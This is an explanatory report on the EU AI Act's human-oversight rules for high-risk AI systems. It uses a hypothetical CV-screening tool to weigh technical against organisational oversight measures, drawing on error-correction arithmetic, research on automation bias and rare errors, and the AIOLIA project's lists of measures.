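# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: are technical or organisational measures more effective?

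## What the AI Act requires, and the two kinds of oversight measure

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, human oversight means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and can step in when it errs. The Act requires this for every "high-risk" system, a legal category that includes software for hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices.

Technical oversight measures are features of the system or its interface, such as a confidence score beside each recommendation, a warning or a stop button. Organisational measures concern how an employer staffs oversight and how it selects, trains, empowers and supervises the people who do it, or holds them to account. The Act requires effective oversight but leaves much of the choice between the two kinds of measure open, so anyone who has to comply needs to know which does more to help a person catch and correct an AI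 error.

### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places strict requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts.

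The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use. Suppose a software company sells a program that scores and ranks job candidates from their applications, and a retail chain uses it to fill shop jobs. The software company is the provider, which the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, paid or free. The retail chain is the deployer, an organisation or person using the system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. The recruiter whom the chain assigns to monitor the tool and step in when it errs is the overseer.

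These roles can change. If the chain used a general-purpose chatbot instead of specialist software to screen CVs, it would become a provider and take on all of a provider's duties, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems from the high-risk class if they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, detect patterns in past human decisions, or do preparatory work for a human assessment. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, a program that only parses CVs or schedules interviews can qualify for this exemption, but one that ranks applicants cannot, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

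In the Commission's draft view, the tool remains high-risk even if one of the chain's recruiters reads the ranking and makes the final choice. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (paragraph 70, quoted by Data Protection Report), because it does not change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. The kind of involvement may help a provider show that its tool does only procedural or preparatory work. But a provider cannot declare the product low-risk just by writing a human review step into the instructions, since high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway.

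That view is provisional, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes the text as a draft, open for consultation until 23 July 2026. The guidelines are also non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 sets out the oversight requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments.

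Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The article does not define "effectively".

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) contrasts this with data protection law, where human oversight typically relates to human dignity. It might be enough for a person to consider the application if the aim were dignity, but because the aim is to reduce risk, the recruiter's oversight works only so far as it leads to fewer or smaller harms.

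The same paragraph directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. This idea comes from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. Griesel and Matschak (2025) note in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that the group treated oversight as one safeguard among several, so intensive testing could make up for weaker human supervision.

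Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider must identify these measures before the system goes on the market, and they must be of one or both of two types. Under 14(3)(a), the provider builds measures into the system where technically feasible. Under 14(3)(b), the provider identifies measures that are suitable for the deployer to implement. For example, the seller of the CV tool might build in a button that returns a rejected candidate to the shortlist. It might also write in the instructions that a recruiter should read a weekly sample of the rejected applications. Because the text allows "either one or both", a provider could in principle rely on built-in measures alone.

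Paragraph 4 lists five abilities. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies. The recruiter knows that the tool reads foreign diplomas badly, and notices when a whole batch of applicants scores near zero.
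- (b) Remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. The recruiter knows whether a score of 72 is a probability, a percentile or neither.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar, for instance before it sends out a day's rejections.

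Automation bias takes two forms. A recruiter may follow wrong advice, turning down a good applicant because the tool gave a low score. Or the recruiter may miss what the tool failed to flag, by never opening the applications it left off the shortlist. This second failure is easy to overlook afterwards because no one disagreed with the tool. The Act mentions the bias in particular for systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker, as the CV tool does. But point (b) requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of the tendency, not that this awareness reduce it. A provider could arguably satisfy the wording with a notice on the screen.

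Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, for example software that matches faces in camera footage against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the double check is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of such systems, so this exception could greatly reduce the rule's scope.

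The two-person biometric check also differs in kind from the abilities in paragraph 4. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a "human in the loop", who must approve an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. The two-person check puts humans in the loop. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires a form of on-the-loop oversight in which the person is also really prepared and able to intervene. In the retail chain, a recruiter who must sign off each rejection is in the loop, while a manager who watches the tool's results and can suspend it is on the loop. One person may hold both jobs, which Baum and Laux treat as a separate design problem.

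### The deployer's duty under Article 26

Article 14 regulates the product, but the people who oversee it work for the deployer, whose duties are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the article's second paragraph says deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 26 does not define those four terms. For the retail chain, a natural reading is that the recruiter can judge an application on its merits (competence), has learned how this tool behaves and fails (training), may overrule the ranking (authority), and has the time and backing to do so (support). The article does not specify how much time or training is required. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when implementing the measures the provider has indicated.

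Deployers have several other duties that affect oversight. They must take "technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they follow the provider's instructions. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

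### What the drafters dropped and what they restored

The balance between product design and workplace arrangements shifted while the Act was being written. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI gave examples of both, according to Griesel and Matschak. A person might have to validate an output before it took effect or review it afterwards, or might monitor the system live and be able to disable it. Designers might also build in limits at which a person takes over the decision.

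A leaked draft of the Act from January 2021 went much further on organisational measures. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, it required providers to specify such measures and users (the term then used for deployers) to follow them. One measure was to ensure that overseers could decide not to use the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences".

The Commission's April 2021 proposal left this out. It let users decide how to organise their own resources, and the words "competence, training and authority" appeared only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duty of its own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it strange that the Act placed no oversight duty directly on users, who only had to follow the provider's instructions. A provider willing to take regulatory risks could write lax instructions, and a user who followed them would not be liable.

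The final law closed most of that gap. Article 26(2) made the recital's three terms a binding duty on deployers and added support as a fourth. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 restored the leaked draft's explicit protection against reprisals. Under Article 14(4)(d) the recruiter must be able to reject the tool's ranking, but a recruiter whose manager objects to these overrides has no express protection under either article, though "authority" and "support" arguably imply it.

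### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article is binding yet. The rules were due to apply to Annex III high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the CV tool, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its stated reasons include the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

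The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so a provider that sold one copy of its CV tool before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the unchanged product. The exemption is temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

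The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it did change some related provisions. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and in those cases it can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, for Annex I systems. The Omnibus also softened the general AI literacy duty in Article 4. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stricter requirement in Article 26(2), that overseers have the necessary competence and training, still applies.

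Because of the delay, there is no record of compliance with these articles, so evidence on what helps overseers has to come from experiments and from AI systems used under other rules.

### Two splits that do not line up

Article 14(3) sorts oversight measures by whether the provider (a) or the deployer (b) puts them in place. The technical/organisational distinction sorts them by what they consist of. A technical measure is a feature of the system or its interface, and an organisational measure is an arrangement for the people who oversee it. Points (a) and (b) therefore do not correspond to technical and organisational measures, as the CV tool shows.

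| Who puts the measure in place | Technical | Organisational |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, by building it in: 14(3)(a) | A stop button; a confidence display | None, since anything built into the system is a feature of it |
| Deployer, as the provider has indicated: 14(3)(b) | The chain switches on a setting that hides scores until the recruiter has recorded a view | A second recruiter reads a sample of rejected applications |
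| Deployer, on its own initiative | The chain's IT staff hold all rejection e-mails until a recruiter releases them | The chain cuts recruiters' caseloads and lets them overrule the ranking |

All measures under Article 14(3)(a) are technical, but not all technical measures fall under it. Deployers can adopt them too, and Article 26(1) requires deployers to take both technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions. Summaries of the law easily blur this. For example, an overview of deployers' duties by VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, describes human oversight as "implemented technically by provider", which ties technical measures to the provider.

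The word "organisational" poses a different problem in AIOLIA, an EU-funded project that worked with academic and industrial partners on six use cases to turn ethical requirements for AI into concrete measures. For human oversight, practitioners in the project proposed only technical measures. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) presents a training framework that grew out of the project, with a portfolio of measures labelled "organisational", "technical" or "both". The organisational measures mainly concern how the provider manages responsible design through its policies, operating procedures and governance, while the technical measures concern the design of the model or system.

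Under that usage, an ethics policy at the software company counts as organisational, but the workload of a recruiter at the retail chain has no obvious place. Under the definition used here, the recruiter's workload is a central case, and the company's ethics policy is an oversight measure only if it changes something for the people who carry out the oversight. A count of "organisational" measures under one definition therefore cannot be used directly as a count under the other.

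### Hard cases

In practice, many measures are both technical and organisational. A workable way to classify them is to ask whether removing the measure would require changing the system in use or the arrangements for the people overseeing it.

A minimum review time is a technical measure if the CV tool greys out the "reject" button for sixty seconds, because removing the delay means changing the software. An instruction in the staff handbook to spend at least a minute on each application is an organisational measure. The software version still has organisational consequences. Two hundred applications at a minute each take three hours and twenty minutes of paid time, and if the chain doesn't change the daily target, recruiters may just wait out the timer while doing something else.

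Planted errors are harder to classify. An employer can slip applications with deliberately wrong scores into the queue and record how many the recruiter catches. This estimates the detection rate, which is the share of reviewed wrong AI outputs that the overseer notices. Software plants the errors and must remove the fake cases before anyone acts on them. But if a supervisor uses the results to retrain or reassign recruiters, the measure is mainly organisational, with a technical instrument, because without the supervisor the errors would still appear in the queue but nobody would act on the misses. If the software instead shows the recruiter each missed error instantly and reports it to no one else, the measure is better classed as a feature of the interface.

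A training simulator is an organisational measure, even though it is software and the provider may well make it. The recruiter practises on it before using the CV tool, and it does not change the tool itself.

Baum and Laux list the things a corrective intervention can act on, including the AI system, the tools of the person working with it, that person, and the organisational context. Although the list was made for another purpose, it can be used to check the classification above. The sixty-second timer acts on the tools, and the simulator acts on the person. Planted errors act on both, which fits their mixed classification.

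An experiment is evidence about the kind of measure that the researchers varied. A study that adds the timer while holding the workload fixed tests a technical measure, whereas one that halves the workload while keeping the timer tests an organisational measure, even though the recruiters in both see the same screen.

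## What it means for oversight to be effective

Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not define "effective". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from the AI system less likely or less severe. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also takes risk reduction as the main aim, but asks what a person needs to achieve it. These conditions help to locate where oversight fails, but comparing how much different measures help also requires measuring their effect on harm.

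### The four conditions

Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it. A recruiter lacks it if they do not know that the CV tool reads foreign diplomas badly, and they will see nothing odd in a low score for someone who studied abroad. Technical measures provide much of this knowledge, because the interface determines what the recruiter sees. But the recruiter also needs training and time. Sterz and colleagues note that someone with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it well enough to respond sensibly.

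Causal power means being able to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does one whose workplace ignores overseers' actions by default. For example, a recruiter may be able to return applicants to the shortlist, but this has no effect if store managers hire from the original ranking. Causal power therefore depends on both technical measures, such as a working stop button, and organisational ones, such as giving overseers the authority to have their decisions followed.

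Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which requires staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Remedies such as shorter shifts, more varied work and enough rest are mainly organisational.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues describe a clear failure, in which a racist overseer of a university admissions system deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. A more ordinary case is a manager who must both guard against unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. An employer can again use organisational measures to deal with these problems, by choosing overseers carefully and giving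 the two duties to different people.

Sterz and colleagues also match 16 factors to the conditions. The five technical ones, which include intervention options and understandable outputs, help only with causal power and epistemic access. Only training helps with all four. This suggests that technical measures alone cannot make an overseer effective, but the mapping rests on reasoning, and Sterz and colleagues say that parts of it still need considerable empirical research. Their list is also not exhaustive. For example, an alarm that detects a drowsy overseer would be a technical aid to self-control.

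Sterz and colleagues find three of the conditions in the abilities that Article 14 of the AI Act lists: epistemic access, causal power and self-control. They find little direct equivalent of fitting intentions, since the law regulates actions rather than motives. A provider and a deployer could therefore meet every requirement in the text and still have an overseer who doesn't care about doing the job well.

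### Counting corrected errors

Breaking monitoring and intervention into steps gives a simple measure:

Errors corrected = wrong outputs × share reviewed × detection rate × share acted on × share put right

Each share applies to what remains from the previous step, so the "share acted on" is the share of noticed errors that the overseer does something about. Epistemic access mostly affects the detection rate, and causal power mostly affects the last two steps. Self-control and fitting intentions can affect every step that depends on the overseer, since a tired or indifferent person may skip cases, miss errors or let them pass.

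In an invented example, the retail chain's CV tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the recruiters review them all. They notice 20 of the errors (40%). They act on only half of those, perhaps because they are busy and each override requires a written justification. They correct 9 of the 10 errors they act on (90%), so 41 of the original 50 remain.

If a better display doubled the detection rate to 80%, the recruiters would correct 18 errors. They would also correct 18 if management stopped requiring a written justification and they acted on everything they noticed. With both changes, they would correct 36. The display therefore adds 9 corrections if recruiters act on half of what they notice, and 18 if they act on all of it. The value of the technical measure depends on the organisational one, and vice versa.

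The weakest step also limits how many errors get corrected. If the recruiters noticed every error but still acted on only half, they would correct only 22 or 23 of the 50. Correcting all the errors they act on, instead of 90%, would add only one correction. So it makes sense to find out which step loses the most errors before choosing a measure.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment checks in the US food-aid programme. It has a similar structure but different roles, with AI flagging errors and people correcting them. Both steps start with an 80% success rate. When staff reviewed only what the AI flagged, lowering either rate to 60% left 17 jurisdictions able to reach the target. The result is the same in both cases because the two rates are multiplied. However, a simulation cannot show how real reviewers behave.

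Real detection rates can be lower than the hypothetical 40%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI, some with planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

The formula treats the steps as separate, but they may affect one another. A display that doubles the number of warnings could leave recruiters with less time to act on each one. Recruiters who learn that nobody heeds their overrides may also stop looking for errors.

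### False overrides

Overseers can also make things worse. A false override replaces a correct AI output with a wrong decision, so the new errors have to come off the total:

Net effect = errors corrected − new errors from false overrides

In the example, the tool gets 950 recommendations right. If the recruiters wrongly override 2% of these, they create 19 new errors while correcting only 9, which leaves 10 more errors than if they had not intervened.

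| Invented arrangement | Errors corrected | New errors | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice 40%, act on half | 9 | 19 | −10 |
| Notice 80%, act on half | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Notice 40%, act on all | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Notice 80%, act on all | 36 | 19 | +17 |

Doubling one step is not enough to break even here. The table also assumes that false overrides stay at 2%, but a recruiter who acts on every suspicion will probably act on more mistaken ones.

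The more accurate the AI, the less room there is for false overrides. When the tool makes 50 errors per 1,000 recommendations, the recruiters in the first row break even if they wrongly override about 0.95% of the correct outputs. At 10 errors per 1,000, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.18%, or fewer than two false overrides per 1,000 recommendations.

*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article by psychologists in In-Mind, reports that when an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the AI alone, though better than the person alone. It cites studies of medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching, among other tasks. Its explanations are that people want to contribute something, underestimate how accurate the AI is, and trust human judgment more. The desire to contribute is awkward for the AI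 Act, because a person whose job is to oversee a system may feel that approving everything looks like doing nothing.

A plain count also treats all errors as equally harmful. In hiring, wrongly rejecting a good applicant may do more damage than inviting a weak one to an interview. Even the first arrangement in the table does more good than harm if each error the recruiters correct would have done more than about 2.1 times as much harm as the average false override. Anyone using the measure for a real system would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error, which is partly a value judgement.

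### Why agreement, override rates and satisfaction mislead

Organisations can work out the net effect only if they know which outputs were wrong. They often don't, so they may be tempted to use figures that are easier to collect.

One measure is the agreement rate, the share of outputs the overseer accepts. In the first arrangement, the recruiters override 10 wrong recommendations and 19 correct ones, so they agree with the tool 97.1% of the time. A perfect overseer would override exactly the 50 wrong ones and agree 95% of the time, while someone who accepted everything unread would agree 100% of the time. High agreement may mean that the AI is good, that the overseer is inattentive, or that the employer discourages disagreement. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Such targets would raise the agreement rate regardless of the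 AI's quality.

The recruiters override 2.9% of the recommendations, but that rate would be the same whether all 29 overrides corrected errors or all 29 introduced new ones. Overseers may also notice errors without overriding them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may decide against overriding when they doubt they could justify it well.

A complete absence of overrides is just as ambiguous, because the records would show only approvals whether or not the person exercised judgment. Baum and Laux argue that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment is not an overseer. But someone who watches closely and deliberately leaves a sound output alone is doing much of what effective oversight involves.

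User satisfaction can be a misleading measure of effective oversight. People who see the AI's answer first tend to shift their judgment towards it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves before they decide seems to partly counter this, but that people then accept the system less. A deployer who chose an interface by satisfaction scores might therefore reject the more effective one.

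Oversight is better measured by how overseers handle errors. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest measuring whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, and comparing the system's performance with and without oversight, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar. The comparison reflects both the errors overseers correct and the correct outputs they wrongly override, provided that someone can establish the right answers.

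Some errors cannot be identified case by case. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as unfair under a threshold set by the provider. Yet no single rejection has to look wrong, and the overseer or a supervisor often has discretion over whether to treat the result as unfair. The formula works best where each output has a right answer.

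### Why rare errors are harder to notice

The detection rate also depends on how often errors occur. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, raised the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more. In a simulated baggage check that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Experience does not remove the effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that clinicians reading mammograms missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%.

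According to Caruso and colleagues, the main cause is that people demand more evidence before they report a target, not that they become worse at telling targets from everything else. As a result, they usually raise fewer false alarms too. This partly helps an overseer, since fewer false alarms should mean fewer false overrides.

Adding reviewers does not always make oversight more effective. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. A majority vote of seven did worse than the average individual. If three reviewers each have a probability *p* of being right, and judge independently,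 the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. For example, if *p* is 48.9%, the students' average detection rate, the majority is right 48.4% of the time.

Remedies for missing rare targets tend to increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven attempted fixes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of trials with many targets, with feedback on whether people had been right, raised detection, and they also raised false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial image-labelling platform. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. Increasing their share from 20% to 50% in the practice-style images that came with feedback reduced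 misses but increased false alarms.

When errors are rare, that can be a bad trade. In the CV example, one extra percentage point of false overrides creates 9.5 new errors. To make up for it, the recruiters in the first arrangement would have to raise their detection rate from 40% to about 82%.

Most of this research concerns visual search, which is a different task from spotting a bad recommendation in a pile of applications. In a study closer to AI oversight, *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked 226 people to classify images of galaxies that an AI system had passed on to humans. People who saw a heavily skewed mix were less accurate on the common type of galaxy, whereas the prevalence effect would predict more mistakes on the rare one. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and doubted their own repeated answers. If overseers react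 in the same way to a long run of correct outputs, they may wrongly override more of them, in addition to or instead of missing errors.

Caruso and colleagues also describe several tasks in which the prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. A recruiter rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, so the laboratory figures may not apply to hiring. Those figures are still a reason to measure detection at the error rate overseers will face in practice, because a test in which half the outputs are wrong could make overseers look much better at detecting errors than they are.

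### Aims that error counts leave out

People want human oversight for reasons besides accuracy. Langer and colleagues list human agency and autonomy, trustworthiness and accountability among its possible aims, alongside reducing risk. Dignity, the usual aim in data protection law, is another. A rejected applicant may want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, even if the outcome would have been the same. Oversight could therefore achieve or miss these other aims regardless of how many errors it corrects.

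Accountability, however, depends on some of the same conditions as error correction. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter who has no authority to change the ranking is therefore not responsible for its errors, though others may still blame them. Gaube and colleagues warn that blame can shift in this way from designers or organisations to overseers, who become scapegoats.

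Legitimacy carries a similar risk. The retail chain could truthfully tell applicants that a recruiter reviews every recommendation, and many would find that reassuring. But in the first arrangement, the recruiters leave 41 of the 50 errors uncorrected and add 19 of their own. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues fear that oversight will be used in this way, to make flawed AI systems acceptable without making them safer.

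## What stakeholders prefer, and how well this is established

People who build and use AI systems may have seen which oversight measures catch errors, so their preferences could be useful evidence. The most specific evidence comes from the EU-funded project AIOLIA. Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, report that AIOLIA participants proposed eight measures for human oversight, all technical. However, all eight came from one team of safety engineers, and the project's full lists also contain organisational oversight measures.

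### How AIOLIA collected its measures

The lists come from six European use cases:

- medical imaging software that helps doctors with diagnosis and treatment
- a tool that helps safety engineers analyse hazards in cars
- a platform that measures how vulnerable employees are to phishing e-mails
- tools that help security professionals detect harmful or illegal content
- virtual characters and personal assistants
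- therapy in which patients talk to a deepfake of a dead relative or of someone who attacked them

Some of these, such as an assistant that tracks exercise and sleep habits, are not obviously high-risk under the AI Act, so the lists reflect views on overseeing AI in general.

In each use case, academics worked with partners from industry or professional practice. They started from ethical principles such as transparency and accountability, broke each principle into components, and listed measures for each component. The industry partners generally wrote the first list, and the academics reviewed and refined it with them over several rounds.

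The templates called for both technical and organisational measures for every component, so the engineers did not leave out organisational measures for human oversight simply because nobody had asked for them. Teams also had to explain why each measure mattered, how to implement it, how to check that it was in place, and what could go wrong without it.

Most teams relied on interviews, but the safety engineers used workshops and hands-on sessions, and the deepfake therapy team drew on earlier published work. The security team got its information from developers and a non-governmental organisation outside the project, and security practitioners could not share sensitive details. Bayerl and colleagues held validation meetings with four of the six teams, meeting the safety engineers twice. They could not hold these meetings with the security and therapy teams because key staff were on leave.

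The teams produced 175 measures, of which 101 were technical and 74 organisational. They listed 11 technical and 13 organisational measures for autonomy, nine of each for over-reliance and deskilling, and 11 technical and three organisational for robustness. Human oversight was the only one of the twelve principles with no organisational measures, as all eight of its measures were technical.

If each measure independently had a 101 in 175 chance of being technical, all eight would be technical only about 1.2% of the time. But the measures were not independent. The same people filled in the same forms, so one team's habits or understanding of the task could have shaped all of them.

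### One team's answers

The eight measures came from a use case run by NIT, which carries out projects for the car industry, and CEA, a French research organisation. NIT is developing an AI tool for System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in complex systems. The tool suggests ways a car's controls could become unsafe, and a safety engineer checks the suggestions.

This was the only team that chose human oversight as a principle. Of the other five, the medical imaging, security and therapy teams put oversight under accountability, the phishing team put it under over-reliance, and the virtual assistant team put it under safety. The summary count for human oversight therefore leaves out whatever these five teams proposed on oversight.

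The six teams also sometimes listed only one kind of measure for a principle. According to the summary table, this happened in seven of the 19 combinations of team and principle. Five had no organisational measures: all three of the medical imaging team's principles, the security team's work on fairness, and the safety engineers' work on human oversight. The other two, both from the therapy team, had no technical measures.

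Pooling the teams' lists hides most of these gaps. Accountability looks balanced, with 12 technical and 10 organisational measures, but the medical imaging team supplied only technical ones and the therapy team only organisational ones. The gap in human oversight remains visible partly because no second team's list could fill it.

### What the full lists contain

The full list of measures in the appendix to the AIOLIA report does not match the count of 8 to 0. The safety engineers divided human oversight into three components and gave three measures for each. By the column headings, seven of the nine are technical and two are organisational.

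| Measure for human oversight | AIOLIA's label | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of safety-critical outputs | Technical | A person signs off each safety assessment, and the interface flags uncertain outputs |
| Planted errors that block the report | Technical | The system halts certification if an engineer accepts a planted error |
| Manual override and safe-fail controls | Technical | A pause function, with procedures and training on when to use it |
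| Decision logs | Technical | Automatic records of AI recommendations, human checks and overrides |
| Version control | Technical | Records of which model and data produced each analysis |
| Assigned responsibilities | Organisational | Defined roles, and a digital sign-off for each critical decision |
| Stated performance limits | Technical | A description of the conditions in which the tool's results are valid |
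| Display of uncertainty | Technical | Warnings when the tool operates outside those conditions |
| Clear documentation | Organisational | Performance figures, known limitations and validation evidence |

Bayerl and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Their summary table has other small errors, giving the sum of 9 and 9 as 17 and the sum of 3 and 2 as 6. The corrected count is still clearly higher for technical measures, at 7 to 2, but it does not support the claim that the engineers proposed nothing else.

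The labels are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. If measures are classified by what removing them would change, the human review is organisational as well as technical, because without it the company would no longer require anyone to sign off the assessments. The override measure also includes staff training. However, the documentation that AIOLIA labels organisational would count as an organisational oversight measure only if it changed how people worked.

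Some labels elsewhere in the appendix are odd. Regular training for safety engineers and a mentoring programme appear under technical headings. So do all 22 of the medical imaging team's measures, including a chart that divides responsibility for AI errors among the manufacturer, the hospital and its clinicians.

The medical imaging team listed three measures for human oversight. Clinicians could send a questionable output for a second review, override any output and record the reason, and see which parts of a report came from the AI. With the engineers' nine, that makes 10 measures labelled technical and 2 labelled organisational. But the second review requires staff, and the team named the burden of reviewing these appeals as an obstacle.

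### Oversight measures filed under other principles

The safety engineers also proposed several organisational oversight measures against over-reliance and deskilling. These included compulsory training on the tool's limits and on automation bias, and an oversight committee that would review how the tool affected safety decisions and protect engineers from pressure to put speed first. To justify the committee, the team cited a survey in which 80% of experts believed that management could misuse the tool to put productivity ahead of safety. The appendix does not give the number of experts, so the percentage may rest on very few people.

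The other teams' lists show a similar pattern. The virtual assistant team's organisational measures for safety include oversight by human moderators. The organisational measures that several teams shared include human validation of high-impact decisions to address over-reliance, and mandatory human review of such decisions for accountability.

Bayerl and colleagues also wrote an overview of human oversight that draws on all the use cases. Its organisational measures include defined oversight roles, training for reviewers, and approval and escalation procedures. For workplace systems, they also include review by human resources staff and worker representatives.

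The accompanying text lists three recurring challenges: automation bias, workload and time pressure, and unclear responsibilities. The last two are organisational problems. To deal with them, Bayerl and colleagues recommend that organisations train reviewers, give them enough time and support their independent judgement. They also recommend override controls and clear interfaces. This overview is hard to reconcile with a general preference for technical oversight measures, although it is the researchers' synthesis and not a vote by the participants.

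### Do people propose what they know?

The phishing team suggested that lists might lean one way because people favour the measures most familiar to them, so "data scientists will likely reach for technical solutions and lawyers governance solutions". Bayerl and colleagues conclude that projects need to consider carefully who takes part.

One team made this remark and AIOLIA did not test it, but the teams' lists fit it fairly well. Across all principles, 23 of the safety engineers' 33 measures were labelled technical, as were all 22 from the medical imaging team, which included two companies that make such software. The therapy team listed only organisational measures for two of its three principles. A stakeholder in that use case thought the person operating the deepfake and the clinical setting mattered more than the technology.

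But these teams differed in their tasks as well as their professions. Developers can add a warning or a confidence score to imaging software, whereas the success of a therapy session may depend much more on the therapist. A better test would give the same case to people from different professions.

Prégent and Grinbaum report that participants in pilot sessions for AIOLIA's training framework approached the same exercise differently depending on their background. Lawyers quickly turned to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers and AI researchers began with technical robustness and safety. Policymakers and civil society representatives often started with discrimination and well-being. Technical experts sometimes spent most of their time on one technical problem.

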